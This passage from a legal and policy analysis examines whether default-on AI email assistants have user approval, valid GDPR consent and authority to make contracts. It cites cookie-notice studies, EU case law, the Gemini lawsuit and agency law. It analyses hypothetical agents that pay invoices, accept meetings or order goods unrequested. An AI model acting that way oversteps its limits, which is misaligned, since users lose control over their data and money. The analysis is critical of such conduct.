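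Tracking mainly benefits advertisers and the apps they pay, while an email assistant does work for its user. People will probably refuse an assistant less often, so the 64% figure doesn't predict how they would respond to one. Tracking is most comparable to an assistant's permission to read email, because in both cases a company collects personal data and the user may not know it.

### Cookie notices

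Many websites ask visitors to accept cookies, small files that can identify a returning browser. Utz, Degeling and colleagues (2019), in *(Un)informed Consent*, varied the cookie notice on a German e-commerce site in three experiments with 82,890 visitors. In one experiment, some visitors saw a list of purposes, such as analytics and marketing, with an empty box beside each, while others saw the same list with every box already ticked. Both groups could submit the form without changing it.

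The researchers then compared their results with records from Cookiebot, a company that supplies notices to other websites. Among visitors who either accepted or declined everything, the shares who accepted were:

| Source | Boxes empty | Boxes already ticked |
|---|---|---|
| German e-commerce site, about 2,600 decisions | 0.2% | 84% |
| Cookiebot, about 3.1 million decisions on 2,000 sites | 6% | 99% |

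Visitors to the German site saw randomly assigned notices, so those in the two columns should have had the same preferences. The site's owner could have reported that 84% agreed, based on the ticked version, or that almost nobody did, based on the empty version. With two plain buttons, "Accept" and "Decline", more visitors accepted than declined. That result is closer to what a required choice would show, although people could still ignore the notice, and many did.

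Visitors' reasons for ignoring the notice resemble the competing explanations for Firefox's low opt-out rate. Of 49 survey respondents who had not clicked, 20 had not seen the notice, 9 thought clicking would have no effect and 6 did not care which data the site collected. The survey was small, and only 0.37% of eligible visitors answered it, but the click rates also show how easily people miss a notice. In the experiment on position, 37% of visitors responded to a notice at the bottom left of the screen, and 3% responded to a bar at the top.

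*Designing Consent* (Farronato, Fradkin and Lin, 2025), a newer field experiment, makes a case for some defaults that favour acceptance. People accepted all cookies more than half the time when the design did not push them, and hiding an option behind extra clicks strongly changed what they chose. Many closed the banner without choosing, and a survey found substantial confusion about what closing it did. Farronato and colleagues calculate that when each site has to ask separately, users do best if the banner shows every option clearly and treats silence as acceptance.

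The argument is that a default should match what most people want so that they don't have to answer. It depends on already knowing what most people want, which a low opt-out rate can't establish. It also depends on mistakes doing little harm, which is true of an unwanted cookie for most people but may not be true of an unwanted payment. The largest gain in the same model came from letting people decide once in their browser instead of answering repeated questions, but the maker of an email assistant needs to ask only once anyway.

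Cookie notices are most relevant to how a maker announces an agentic feature. Visitors to the German site typically took four to eight seconds to respond, and people are unlikely to spend much longer on a message about a new email assistant. If they press "continue" under a box that is already ticked, the maker learns little about whether they want the assistant to pay their invoices.

### From settings to preferences

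In *Revealed-Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, the economists Goldin and Reck (2020) work out how much a default can reveal about what people want. They start with people who go against the default, which for the example assistant means turning it on under opt-in or off under opt-out. These active choosers did not simply accept the setting they were given, and they would make the same choice under either default.

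In the invented figures, 20% of users choose "on" regardless, 5% choose "off" regardless, and the remaining 75% are passive.

> share of active choosers who want the feature = 20 ÷ (20 + 5) = 80%

For everyone together, the answer depends on an unknown number, *q*, the share of passive users who want the assistant:

> share of all users who want the feature = 20% + 75% × *q*

The share of all users who want the assistant ranges from 20%, if no passive user wants it, to 95%, if all of them do. It is 80% only if *q*, the share of passive users who want it, is 80%, the same as among active users. A majority wants the assistant if *q* is above 40%, but the switch-off rate doesn't show whether it is.

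The calculation rests on four assumptions:

- What people want does not depend on the default. This could fail if someone would welcome the assistant but resents a maker that switches it on unasked.
- Which default people get is unrelated to what they would choose. Random assignment ensures this. Comparing early adopters with later customers does not.
- Active choosers choose what they really prefer. This fails if they share a mistake that has nothing to do with the default, such as overrating how well the assistant detects fraudulent invoices. The Google users who changed their minds after trying Bing suggest that such mistakes are common.
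- The default pushes everyone it affects in the same direction, so there are no contrarians.

Without the last assumption, at least 80% of active choosers in this example still want the assistant, but the range for all users widens to 15–100%.

The method requires an opt-in rate, which the Firefox figures don't include. Suppose AI in Firefox were a single feature, on by default, and 1% of users turned it off. If 20% would have turned it on under opt-in, about 95% of active choosers would want it. If only 1% would have turned it on, that share would be 50%. Mozilla gave everyone the same default, so nobody can tell which estimate is closer to the truth.

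Goldin and Reck applied their method to the pension plan that Madrian and Shea studied, using a slightly different sample. About 63% of employees were active choosers, and 78% of those wanted to be in the plan. Among all employees, the share who wanted to be in it could be anywhere from 49%, the participation rate under opt-in, to 86%, the rate under automatic enrolment.

Passive employees did not seem to resemble active ones. In groups of similar age, sex, race and pay, those with more active choosers also tended to have more people who wanted the pension. When Goldin and Reck adjusted for these characteristics, their estimate for passive employees fell from 78% to 71%. It fell to 56% when they assumed that people stay passive because they have little to gain from choosing. All three estimates used the same records of who joined, and differed only because of what the economists assumed about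 people who had not made a choice.

Another possible view, which Goldin and Reck allow for, is that passive users have no real preference, so the 80% among active choosers is all there is to know about users' preferences. This is easier to accept for a menu's colour than for the example assistant, because a person with no opinion about AI still has an interest in not paying a false invoice.

### What to measure before claiming approval

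A maker should first ask a random sample of users whether the assistant is on, what it may do without asking and how to turn it off, then compare their answers with their actual settings. Suppose 1% of all users have turned a feature off but only 5% know that they can. Then 20% of the people who knew about the switch used it. That figure may overstate how many would opt out if everyone knew, because people who dislike a feature are more likely to look for the switch.

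The next measurement is how many people switch after a clear notice. The notice should describe what the assistant does, including payments, and contain the switch itself. The maker should also record how many people opened it, given how many visitors to the German site never saw theirs. If the maker tests the notice under both defaults, it learns something about passive users as well. With invented results:

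| Share with the assistant on | No notice | Clear notice containing the switch |
|---|---|---|
| On by default | 95% | 80% |
| Off by default | 20% | 25% |

The notice prompts 15% of users to turn the assistant off under opt-out, and 5% to turn it on under opt-in. In total, it leads 20% of users to make a choice instead of keeping the default. Only a quarter of them want the assistant, compared with 80% of the people who chose without a reminder. The possible share of all users who want the assistant narrows from 20–95% to 25–80%. Goldin and Reck derive this comparison for any change that makes people less sensitive to a default without altering what they want, such as more time or a simpler way to opt out. A notice that praises the assistant would not qualify, because it might alter what people want.

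A required choice comes closest to a direct answer. The maker would ask a random group of users to pick "on" or "off", shown with equal prominence. If 1,000 people responded and 60% chose "on", the margin of error would be about 3 percentage points, far narrower than either range above. Since Apple's wording alone moved answers by 12 points, the maker should test more than one version of the question and publish the text. It should also ask again after a month of use, when people have seen what the assistant gets right and wrong.

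A maker that wants to claim approval for a function, such as automatic payments, would have to ask about that function separately. The example assistant has one switch for four functions, so someone who likes the drafted replies but fears the payments can only keep both or turn both off. In Firefox, where people could choose separately, three times as many turned off specific features as turned off everything.

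## Whether users have consented to the use of their data

The example assistant has to read the user's mailbox before it can answer, accept, cancel or pay anything. In the invented figures, 9.5 million people have it on, and 2 million of them would have switched it on themselves. Those 2 million may be pleased with it, but they haven't consented to it, because the maker switched it on and they have done nothing to agree.

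### What makes consent valid

Much of the theory of consent comes from medicine. In *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), the bioethicists Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp distinguish two meanings of informed consent. In the first, a person has consented when the procedure satisfies an institution's rules, for example with a signed form. In the second, which they call autonomous authorisation, a person intentionally permits someone else to do something, with substantial understanding and free of other people's control. A hospital can hold a correctly signed form from a patient who understood none of it, and a software maker may likewise have a record of millions of clicks on "continue" from users who didn't understand what they were permitting.

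Valid consent in the second sense has four conditions:

- Disclosure: the person receives the facts that matter to the decision.
- Understanding: the person grasps those facts, and also grasps that agreeing gives permission.
- Voluntariness: nobody forces or manipulates the person into agreeing.
- Authorisation: the person actually gives permission, which is more than putting up with what happens.

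Faden and Beauchamp treat disclosure as a means to understanding, so someone who already knows the facts can consent without hearing them again. They don't require complete understanding, since no patient has it. They hold that consent can still be voluntary when someone has been persuaded with reasons, but not when they have been coerced. Manipulation lies between the two, and its effect on consent depends on how hard it is to resist. A default doesn't threaten anyone, but it can influence people who don't notice it and therefore can't resist it.

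A user who says nothing can still meet the first three conditions, since the maker may have explained the assistant well, and the user may have understood the explanation and felt no pressure. The fourth condition, giving permission, is harder to meet through silence, although silence does sometimes give permission. In *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979), the philosopher A. John Simmons gives the example of a chairman who proposes a new time for a meeting and asks for objections. Nobody speaks, and their silence counts as agreement because they know they have been asked, know how to object, have enough time to do it and would lose little by objecting.

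A user's silence after an update rarely shows consent. On the German shopping site that Utz and colleagues studied, only 3% of visitors responded to a cookie notice at the top of the screen, so a software maker can't assume that users who don't respond know they were asked anything. The maker could send a message and wait for each user to confirm having read it, but it could just as easily use that message to ask for a yes or no.

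Some users would have agreed if asked, but that doesn't mean they consented. Doctors treat unconscious patients on the assumption that they would want treatment because there is no way to ask them, but the maker of an email program can ask its users.

### Consent under the GDPR

The GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, makes similar conditions legal requirements. Under Article 4(11), consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and given through a statement or a clear affirmative action. The regulation's preamble says that silence, pre-ticked boxes and inactivity do not count as consent, but that ticking a box can. Britain kept these rules when it left the EU and has since amended parts of them.

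In the leading case on defaults, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in 2019 that a box ticked in advance did not produce valid consent. The German company Planet49 had run a prize draw in 2013 and shown entrants an already ticked box that allowed it to place cookies that followed their browsing. A federation of consumer organisations sued. A person who leaves a tick in place may not have read the text or even seen the box, so nobody can tell objectively whether that person agreed. Pressing the button to enter the draw didn't count as consent either, because it showed only that the person wanted to take part.

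The maker of the example assistant has a weaker case than Planet49, because Planet49's entrants at least had to go past the pre-ticked box to reach the button. Article 7 of the GDPR also requires a company that relies on consent to be able to prove it. The maker can tell from its records which accounts have the assistant on, but not which users would have chosen it.

Requiring users to choose would solve that problem but might not solve the others. Consent must be specific, and under the preamble, it is presumed not to be free if people can't agree separately to different uses of their data where that would be appropriate. One switch covers all four of the assistant's functions, so even users who deliberately press "yes" might not validly consent to each of them.

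People must also be able to withdraw consent at any time, as easily as they gave it. This is a problem for the argument that doing nothing can amount to consent, because using any off switch takes more effort than doing nothing. Withdrawal also applies only to the future. If the assistant has already accepted a meeting, turning it off stops it from reading the calendar further, but the organiser still knows when the user is free.

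### Data protection by default

Whether or not a company relies on consent, Article 25(2) also requires its default settings to limit the use of personal data to what is necessary for each specific purpose. The limit covers how much data the company collects, what it does with the data, how long it stores them and who can see them.

Some features can still be on by default. A spam filter scans all incoming mail by default, and few people would want to receive spam until they found the setting. The dispute is over how to describe the purpose of using the data. Nearly the whole mailbox looks necessary if the purpose is "handling the user's email", but the assistant needs no data if the purpose is sending and receiving messages, which is what the user installed the program to do.

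The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, has issued guidelines on Article 25 of the GDPR that limit how freely a software maker can describe its purpose for using data. Default data processing may cover only what a lawful purpose strictly requires, so the maker must first have a legal basis for running the assistant. The maker can't create that basis by writing a broad purpose into its privacy notice.

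Even with a legal basis, access to the entire mailbox would be hard to defend. The DRCF warns that developers may be tempted to give agents unrestricted access to data to improve their performance. It recommends limiting access to what a task requires, much as employers give staff different levels of access. The example assistant might therefore open messages that contain an invoice but not family correspondence. To find these invoices, it could check the sender and subject first and read the full text only when those suggest a bill.

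### Contract and legitimate interests

Consent is one of six legal bases for using personal data under Article 6 of the GDPR, and the maker needs only one. Three of the others concern legal duties, emergencies and public tasks, which have little to do with an email assistant. The remaining two are contract, which covers data use necessary to perform an agreement with the user, and legitimate interests, which covers data use that serves a lawful aim without unduly harming the people concerned.

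The Court of Justice examined both in *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (2023). The Bundeskartellamt, Germany's competition authority, had ordered Meta to stop combining users' Facebook data with data from its other services and from outside websites unless the users agreed. Meta argued, among other things, that it needed the combined data to provide the personalised service users had signed up for.

The Court held that a company can rely on the contract basis only if the data use is objectively indispensable to something central to the agreement. The company must show that it could not provide the main service without that use. It isn't enough for the use to be helpful or mentioned in the contract. A company that offers several services people can use independently must meet this test for each one.

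The example assistant fails this test as shipped, because the program already sent and received email without it. The result could change once a user asks for the assistant, because the maker would then be fulfilling a request, and the assistant can't pay invoices without reading them. Opting in can therefore make data use lawful as a request for a service, without being "consent" in the GDPR's sense. The maker would need separate consent, or some other legal basis, for anything the service doesn't require, such as using the messages to train a model.

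Legitimate interests are the maker's best hope for a default-on feature. The Court divides this test into three parts:

1. The company, or someone else, has a lawful interest in the data use. Offering customers a useful function would probably qualify.
2. The data use is strictly necessary, meaning that no less intrusive method would serve the interest about as well. The maker would have to explain why a setup screen that asks people first would not do.
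3. People's own interests and rights don't outweigh the company's interest. Much depends on what they can reasonably expect.

Meta lost on the third part over advertising because the Court held that users of a free social network could not reasonably expect it to personalise advertisements with their data without their consent. The case is stronger for an assistant that works for the user than for an advertising system. People who use email expect software to sort and search their messages, and might not be surprised if it suggested a reply to a message they had just opened. They are much less likely to expect it to look for bills overnight and pay them.

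People can also object to data use that rests on legitimate interests, which in practice gives them an opt-out. This is therefore the basis that naturally suits a default-on feature, provided the feature passes all three parts of the test.

In the same judgment, the Court held that users can validly consent to a dominant company's use of their data, but that dominance counts against finding their consent free. Users must be able to refuse data uses that the service doesn't need and still use a version of the service without them, for which the company may charge an appropriate fee if necessary. An email provider that made users either accept its assistant or close their accounts would be unlikely to obtain free consent.

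### Access to the user's device

Software that arrives in an update may have to satisfy a second law. Article 5(3) of the 2002 ePrivacy Directive requires a company to get consent before storing information on someone's device or accessing information already there, even if the information isn't personal. The directive exempts access whose only purpose is to transmit a communication and access that is strictly necessary for an online service the user has explicitly requested.

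Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive has no exception for legitimate interests, and a feature that is on by default doesn't qualify as a service the user requested. If the example assistant runs on a phone and sends the maker any information from messages stored there, the maker probably needs consent for that step even if it has a legal basis under the GDPR. If the assistant reads mail on the maker's own servers, Article 5(3) doesn't cover the reading. In this respect, a maker can face a stricter rule for software on the device than for software in a data centre, although many users would consider the device more private.

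### Where the Digital Omnibus stands

The European Commission proposed changes to both laws in its Digital Omnibus package of November 2025. The original text would have let companies rely on legitimate interests for developing and operating AI systems, subject to a balancing test, and would have given people an unconditional right to object. "Operating" could include an assistant that reads email, so the proposal would have strengthened the case for opt-out.

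National governments have since rewritten much of the package. In *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, welcomed an early compromise text that dropped several changes to the GDPR's core, including a new definition of personal data and new rules on automated decisions. The Council of the EU announced on 21 October, in *Digital rulebook* (2026), that the governments had agreed their negotiating position. According to White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, this position keeps the present definition of personal data, permits the use of sensitive data to train AI models under new safeguards, and clarifies the lawful ground for using personal data in training.

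Rudl (2026) wrote in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that the governments' position would make most uses of data easier, often at the expense of data protection. In *AI*, the campaign group noyb called the decision "digital expropriation" and said it created massive loopholes. These objections mainly concern training, which is a different use from reading a person's mail to answer it. A maker that trains models on mailboxes would gain more from the Council's text than one that only runs an assistant.

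The Council also listed cases in which access to a device would need no consent. According to White, these include access that is necessary to provide a service, measure an audience or keep the device secure. The effect on default-on features would depend heavily on whether the final law keeps the condition that the user must have requested the service. Without that condition, a maker could say that reading the device was necessary to provide an assistant the user had not requested.

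None of this is law yet, so the existing rules still apply. *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (MLex, 2026) reported that a joint draft from two European Parliament committees in June largely preserved the safeguards on individual rights and automated decisions. In October, however, *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) described the Parliament's camps as still far from agreement. In December, *Digital Omnibus*, by the employers' organisation Svenskt Näringsliv, reported that the Parliament had paused its negotiations because of a split within the EPP, its largest political group. Final talks with the Council can't start until the Parliament has a position.

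The "omnibus" that passed in 2026 amends the AI Act, which regulates AI systems themselves. EU legislators reached a deal on it on 7 May, while talks on the GDPR continued, according to *All Eyes on AI* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

### Purposes that nobody can list in advance

A person who tells an agent to "sort out my trip" can't know which files it will open or which companies will receive their details, whereas consent to a newsletter covers one use of one email address. The DRCF calls part of this problem the bundling of actions. A shopping agent might collect personal data from several sources and share some of it with third parties to complete an order, without the user experiencing either step as a separate decision. The regulators question whether consumers will know what they have asked an agent to do and when it will check back with them.

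The GDPR requires consent to be for specific purposes, so a vaguely worded request isn't enough. Asking users about every file isn't a solution either, because it can lead to the "consent fatigue" the DRCF warns of, in which people tire of requests and agree automatically.

A better approach is to let people consent to a class of actions with clear limits. A patient who agrees to an appendix operation doesn't approve each cut, but knows that the surgeon won't operate on a knee. The maker could likewise ask for permission to "read invoices from companies you have paid before, in order to pay them". The assistant would then have to ask about a bill from a new company. Permission to "help with your email" sets no such limit, so a user who later learned what the assistant had done couldn't tell whether it had exceeded that permission.

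The DRCF suggests setting limits on the data sources an agent may use and at the point where it needs payment details. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, will have to address these questions in more detail. Wilson Sonsini notes that regulations of May 2026 require the ICO to write a code of practice on AI and automated decisions. The code won't be binding, but courts will have to take it into account where relevant.

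### Sensitive data in a mailbox

A mailbox may contain a clinic's test result, a union membership renewal and a message from a church. Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits the use of data that reveal details such as a person's health, religion, politics or sexual orientation, unless one of a short list of exceptions applies. The list does not include contract or legitimate interests. For an ordinary email assistant, the only realistic exception is explicit consent, which requires an express statement about the sensitive data.

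In *Meta v Bundeskartellamt*, the Court held that when a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them at the time, the prohibition on processing sensitive data covers the whole set if it includes even one sensitive item. Few adults have a mailbox with no sensitive messages, so it is hard for a company to avoid the prohibition by arguing that most messages are harmless.

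Taken literally, that reasoning might also prohibit spam filters and search, which go through the same messages. A software maker could answer that the Court was judging a company that collected data to build profiles, and that scanning past a clinic's letter to find an unpaid bill is different. This argument is stronger for a filter that ignores what a message means than for a language model that has to interpret it, and an assistant that cancels a subscription to a fertility app has plainly used the information.

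### Correspondents who never agreed

In most email conversations, someone else writes about half of the messages. If Anna uses the assistant and Ben writes to her about his divorce, Anna can agree to the use of her own data but can't consent on Ben's behalf. The maker has no relationship with Ben and may not know who he is.

The GDPR usually doesn't apply to Anna, because it exempts purely personal and household activities, but that exemption doesn't cover the company that provides the software. For ordinary data about Ben, the company would probably rely on legitimate interests. The European Data Protection Board accepted that approach for "silent parties" in its 2020 guidelines on payment services. If Anna lets an app read her bank account, the app's provider also receives data about the people she pays. It may use that data to provide the service Anna requested, within what those people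 could reasonably expect, but not for its own further purposes.

By the same reasoning, an assistant could read Ben's message to draft Anna's answer once she had asked for one, but its maker could not use the message to build a profile of Ben. The reasoning is harder to apply to a default-on assistant, because it depends on somebody having requested the service.

The guidelines leave a gap for sensitive data. Ben's account of his illness falls under Article 9, and he hasn't given explicit consent. No exception fits well, and the maker can't realistically ask everyone who has emailed one of its customers for consent. The practical answer is to use as little of this data as possible by processing the message only when Anna is dealing with it, storing nothing separately and keeping the message out of training.

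Laws on the secrecy of communications add another difficulty. Article 5(1) of the ePrivacy Directive prohibits outsiders from intercepting or monitoring messages without the consent of "the users concerned". Since the end of 2020, the directive has covered internet email services as well as telephone companies. "Users" can mean everyone in the conversation, in which case Anna's permission would not be enough. It is less clear whether an assistant that Anna chose counts as an outsider, but software is easier to regard as her own tool if she switched it on.

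### Employees and their administrators

At work, an administrator may accept a feature, or leave it on, for thousands of colleagues whose data it reads. Their silence isn't consent, and even if they said yes, it would be doubtful that they had consented freely. European regulators believe employees can rarely do so, because they may be afraid to refuse an employer who pays their salary.

The employer therefore usually needs another basis, most often legitimate interests, and has to tell employees what the software does with their data. It may also have to formally assess the risks before the processing starts and, in some countries, consult a works council. An administrator can't do any of this without knowing that the feature has been added.

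When a software maker handles data for a business customer, it normally acts as a "processor", which may use the data only on the customer's documented instructions. If the maker turns on an assistant that reads employees' mail and the administrator says nothing, it is hard to identify an instruction. A contract might say that new features form part of the service, and the maker could call that a standing instruction. But a processor that decides for itself what to do with the data becomes legally responsible as a "controller" and must find its own legal basis. GitHub's October policy for Copilot carries less of this risk when a feature stays inactive until a developer uses it.

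Employees also need to be able to find out what happened. Turki (2026), on Netzpolitik's *Digitaler Omnibus* page, reported that a European Trade Union Institute study concluded the Commission's proposal would weaken employees' data rights. Uber drivers have used their right to see their data to defend their labor rights.

The same issue arises with children in schools. On 1 December 2026, a group of law firms sued Google in Texas on behalf of students and parents, asking the court to order the company to disable AI features in its education products. One of the firms, Tech Justice Law, calls the features compulsory in its press release, *Class Action Lawsuit Demands Google End Compulsory AI Features in Education Setting*. The claims are still allegations.

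### California's definition of consent

California's privacy act defines consent in nearly the same words as the GDPR, but adds that accepting broad terms of use, closing a window or hovering over content doesn't count. The act also excludes any agreement that a company obtains through a dark pattern, an interface design that deceives, manipulates or obstructs users so that they make choices they otherwise wouldn't. Clicking a large "yes" beside a barely legible "no" might therefore not count as consent.

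The definition has less effect than it seems to, because Californian companies seldom need consent. A company in Europe must have a legal basis before it uses personal data, whereas one in California can generally start after giving notice, and people may then tell it to stop certain uses, such as selling their data. The act requires consent only in particular situations, such as selling the data of a child under 16 or resuming the sale of a person's data after they have opted out.

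Under the act, the contents of a person's messages, including email, count as sensitive information unless the company is the intended recipient. Users can restrict the company's use of this information largely to what an average consumer would expect from the service they requested. This is an opt-out right, so it doesn't protect users of the example assistant who take no action.

### The Gmail lawsuit

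A California case came close to testing default-on access to a mailbox. Thomas Thele and another user sued Google in federal court in November 2025. They said the company had once asked users to opt in to its Gemini assistant as a "smart" feature, but later switched it on by default in Gmail, Chat and Meet. Thele said he had neither turned the setting on nor been told of the change, according to the National Law Review. Google denied any wrongdoing.

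One of the plaintiffs' claims against Google rested on a 1967 wiretapping law. California Insider's *Google Sued for Allegedly Using Gemini AI Tool to Track Users' Private Communications* explains that the law prohibits secretly recording confidential communications unless all parties consent. If that law applied to an email assistant, its maker would also need consent from the user's correspondents, which no setting in the user's own account could provide.

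On 7 July 2026 Judge Noel Wise dismissed the consumer lawsuit over Google's Gemini without deciding whether a default can amount to consent. The judge found that the plaintiffs had not shown a concrete injury, which federal courts require before they will hear a claim. According to Wen, a litigation lawyer, the plaintiffs had described what Gemini could do with their messages but not what it had done. They also couldn't ask for an order against future harm, since they could remove the risk by turning the feature off. Reuters' *Google defeats consumer lawsuit over Gemini data tracking claims* (2026) reports that the judge gave them 21 days to amend and refile.

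The ruling makes silent reading difficult to challenge, because people can rarely see which messages a company's software has read. Judge Wise noted that the plaintiffs had not observed any use of their data, for example in targeted advertisements. An agentic feature leaves more evidence, because a user of the example assistant could point to a payment or an accepted invitation and identify the message that prompted it. The argument about switching the feature off also applies only to people who know it is on, and passive users may not know.

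Google did less well a few weeks earlier in a case about its Chrome browser. Mealey's reported in *Chrome Users Allowed To Pursue Federal Wiretap Act, Privacy Claims Against Google* (2026) that a judge in Oakland let several privacy claims proceed, partly because Google had not shown at that early stage that users had consented to the data collection. So if a claim isn't dismissed for lack of injury, a company may have to prove that users consented instead of assuming it from a setting.

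European regulators can investigate a default setting without waiting for a user to prove harm, and they can order the company to change it.

### The example assistant, action by action

The assistant is hypothetical, so the following table gives predictions of whether the European rules would allow each of its functions to be on by default without anyone's consent.

| Function | Data it needs | Best basis without consent | Main obstacle |
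|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts replies | The message and earlier ones in the conversation | Legitimate interests, if it reads only a message the user is answering | Sensitive data, including the correspondent's |
| Accepts meetings | Invitations and the calendar | Legitimate interests, but only weakly | It tells other people when the user is free |
| Cancels subscriptions | Receipts and renewal notices from the whole mailbox | Contract, once the user asks for it | Subscriptions can reveal health, religion or politics |
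| Pays invoices | Invoices, bank details and payment history | Contract, once the user asks for it | Nobody asked for it |

Drafting replies comes closest to complying with Article 25(2). The maker could show a "draft a reply" button by default and let the assistant read a conversation only when someone presses it. As shipped, however, the assistant reads the whole mailbox and prepares drafts nobody asked for, which is difficult to reconcile with the article.

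When an assistant answers a meeting invitation, it reveals whether the user is free. Under Article 25(2) of the GDPR, default settings must not make personal data accessible to an indefinite number of people without the user's intervention. If the assistant answers every invitation, any stranger can find out the user's availability by sending one. Limiting it to known contacts would reduce the problem, but the user should choose those contacts, since a frequent correspondent may be a former partner with whom the user doesn't want to share their schedule.

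To cancel unwanted subscriptions, the assistant has to look through the user's subscriptions and judge which ones are no longer needed. It may learn that the user has stopped paying for a dating service or still belongs to a political party, so the maker should ask for explicit consent. The maker should also expect the rules on automated decisions to apply, because ending a contract changes the user's legal position. The DRCF believes a person must supervise an agent that uses personal information to make decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Having the user approve each cancellation from a proposed list would meet that concern and would probably lead to fewer mistakes.

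Paying invoices requires the most data and shares it with the most companies, including the bank and the supplier. Once a user has asked for automatic payments, most of this use and sharing is necessary to carry out the request, although a bill from a clinic still requires explicit consent. Without such a request, the maker cannot plausibly claim that people expect the function. A user who agrees to let the assistant read invoices has consented only to the use of their information, and the maker needs separate authority to spend their money.

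## Whether the feature has authority to buy and make contracts

A user can let a feature use their data without giving it authority to buy things or make contracts, just as an accountant may have permission to read all of a client's bank statements but no power to order a van in the client's name. Unlike consent to data use, which is between the user and the software maker, this authority also affects other people, because a shop may demand payment from the user for something the software ordered.

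### How one person can bind another

Agency law determines when the acts of one person, the agent, bind another, the principal. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of American law that courts often follow, describes three main ways this can happen. English law has close equivalents.

- Actual authority: the principal's words or conduct lead the agent to believe, reasonably, that the principal wants the act done.
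- Apparent authority: the principal's words or conduct lead a third party, such as a shop, to believe reasonably that the agent may act for the principal.
- Ratification: the agent acts without authority, and the principal approves the act afterwards.

All three depend on something the principal says or does. The maker turned the example assistant on, so the setting isn't evidence of what the user wants. A passive user could still give actual authority later. Someone who has watched the assistant pay the electricity bill for six months and left it running may well have shown that they want it to continue.

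Apparent authority is harder to judge. The supplier's belief has to come from something the customer did, so a statement generated by the software that it acts for the customer isn't enough. A supplier that receives a cancellation from a customer's own email address has good reason to think the customer sent it, but a court would have to decide whether the customer created that belief just by continuing to use the account after an update. A person can also lose the right to deny authority by carelessly letting others rely on it, so a user who noticed one unwanted order and did nothing would be in a weaker position to dispute the next.

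To ratify a transaction, the principal must know the important facts and accept the whole transaction. Users who never notice an order therefore can't ratify it, however long they stay silent.

### Software as a tool

These rules assume that the agent is a person or a company. The Restatement treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it, as does the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model law that every American state except New York has adopted. UETA defines an "electronic agent" as a program that can start or answer a transaction without anyone reviewing it.

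Under section 14 of the UETA, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no human knew what the agents did or read the terms. An electronic agent and a human can also form one, as when a shopper orders from an automated website. So a party can't avoid a contract merely because a machine made it.

Section 14 doesn't settle whose electronic agent a program is. According to the official comments, the intention a contract requires comes from how someone programmed and used the machine, and an electronic agent works without further attention once a party has activated it. A wholesaler that writes and starts its own ordering program has done all of these things. With a default-on feature, the maker wrote and activated the program, and the user may not know it exists. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 also protects contracts made by electronic agents, but only if the software's action is legally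 attributable to the person the contract would bind.

The UETA lets people undo some mistakes. Someone who types the wrong quantity into a shop's automated system can cancel if the system gave no chance to correct the error and the person reports it promptly. The rule covers a human's error in dealing with the other side's automated system, and doesn't help a user whose own assistant ordered the wrong thing.

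In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal decided whose knowledge counts when programs trade with no human watching. After a fault on a currency exchange, a trading firm's program sold ether, a digital currency, for about 250 times its market price. The exchange reversed the trades and argued that the contracts were void for mistake. The court looked at what the program's author had known, found that he hadn't known the buyers were mistaken, and upheld the contracts. That approach worked because the firm's director had written the program, which always gave the same output for the same input. The user of an email assistant didn't write the assistant and can't predict its output as exactly.

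The United Nations' trade law commission, UNCITRAL, published a model law on automated contracting in 2024. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, it attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose. Someone who uses an email program to write letters isn't obviously using it to buy ink. The model law has no force until a country adopts it.

An American appeals court recently considered Comet, a shopping agent from the AI company Perplexity that its users had chosen. Amazon had obtained a preliminary injunction against Comet, arguing that it breached Amazon's terms of use by finding and buying products for consumers. The law firm Bristows noted that the court paused the injunction in March 2026. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), by lawyers at the Irish firm William Fry, reports that the court has since set it aside. The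 court held, on the evidence so far, that the user who directs the agent is the person who accesses Amazon's systems under a federal anti-hacking law. The ruling concerns access to a website and doesn't decide who must pay for an order. It also relies on the user having directed the agent, which a passive user has not done.

### An order nobody asked for

The example assistant doesn't shop, so a simpler invented case is useful here. An update lets a printer order its own ink, the function is on by default, and a $60 cartridge arrives. Under American agency law, the result would probably depend on what the owner did before and after the order:

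| What the owner did | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Switched ordering on with a limit of $100 | The owner must pay, because the order was within actual authority |
| Switched it on with a limit of $50 | The order exceeded actual authority, but the owner may have to pay if the shop could not have known of the limit |
| Saw earlier orders arrive and left the function on | The owner probably must pay, because the conduct suggests agreement |
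| Didn't know about the function and sent the ink back | The owner probably owes nothing |
| Didn't know, but learned what had happened and used the ink | The owner must pay, having ratified the order |

The printer's maker would probably rely on its terms of service, which might state that the owner authorises every order the printer places. American courts often enforce terms that customers haven't read, as long as the company gave reasonable notice and the customer did something to accept them. The argument is weaker when the company adds the clause after the sale and treats continued use as acceptance. Consumers have more protection in the EU, where, under a 1993 directive on unfair contract terms, a standard term does not bind them if it creates a significant imbalance contrary to good faith. The directive's list of terms that may be unfair includes those the consumer had no real chance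 to read before agreeing.

If the owner owes nothing, the shop may pursue the printer's maker instead. People who claim to act for someone without authority normally have to compensate the other party for relying on that claim. It is unsettled whether this rule applies to a company whose software placed the order. A maker looks more like an agent than a tool seller does if it runs the software on its own servers and decides when the software acts. If a court treated the maker as an agent, the maker would also owe the owner loyalty and could not secretly take a commission from the shop.

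### European rules that require an express act

EU law leaves most questions about forming contracts to member states. The European Law Institute's *ELI Interim Report on EU Consumer Law and Automated Decision Making* examines contracts made by automated means under Articles 9 to 11 of the E-Commerce Directive. Those articles require member states to allow electronic contracts, and require online sellers to confirm orders and let customers correct mistakes in them. They don't determine who is bound by an unrequested order.

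The Consumer Rights Directive of 2011 gives passive users more help. Three of its rules prevent a trader from treating inaction as agreement to pay:

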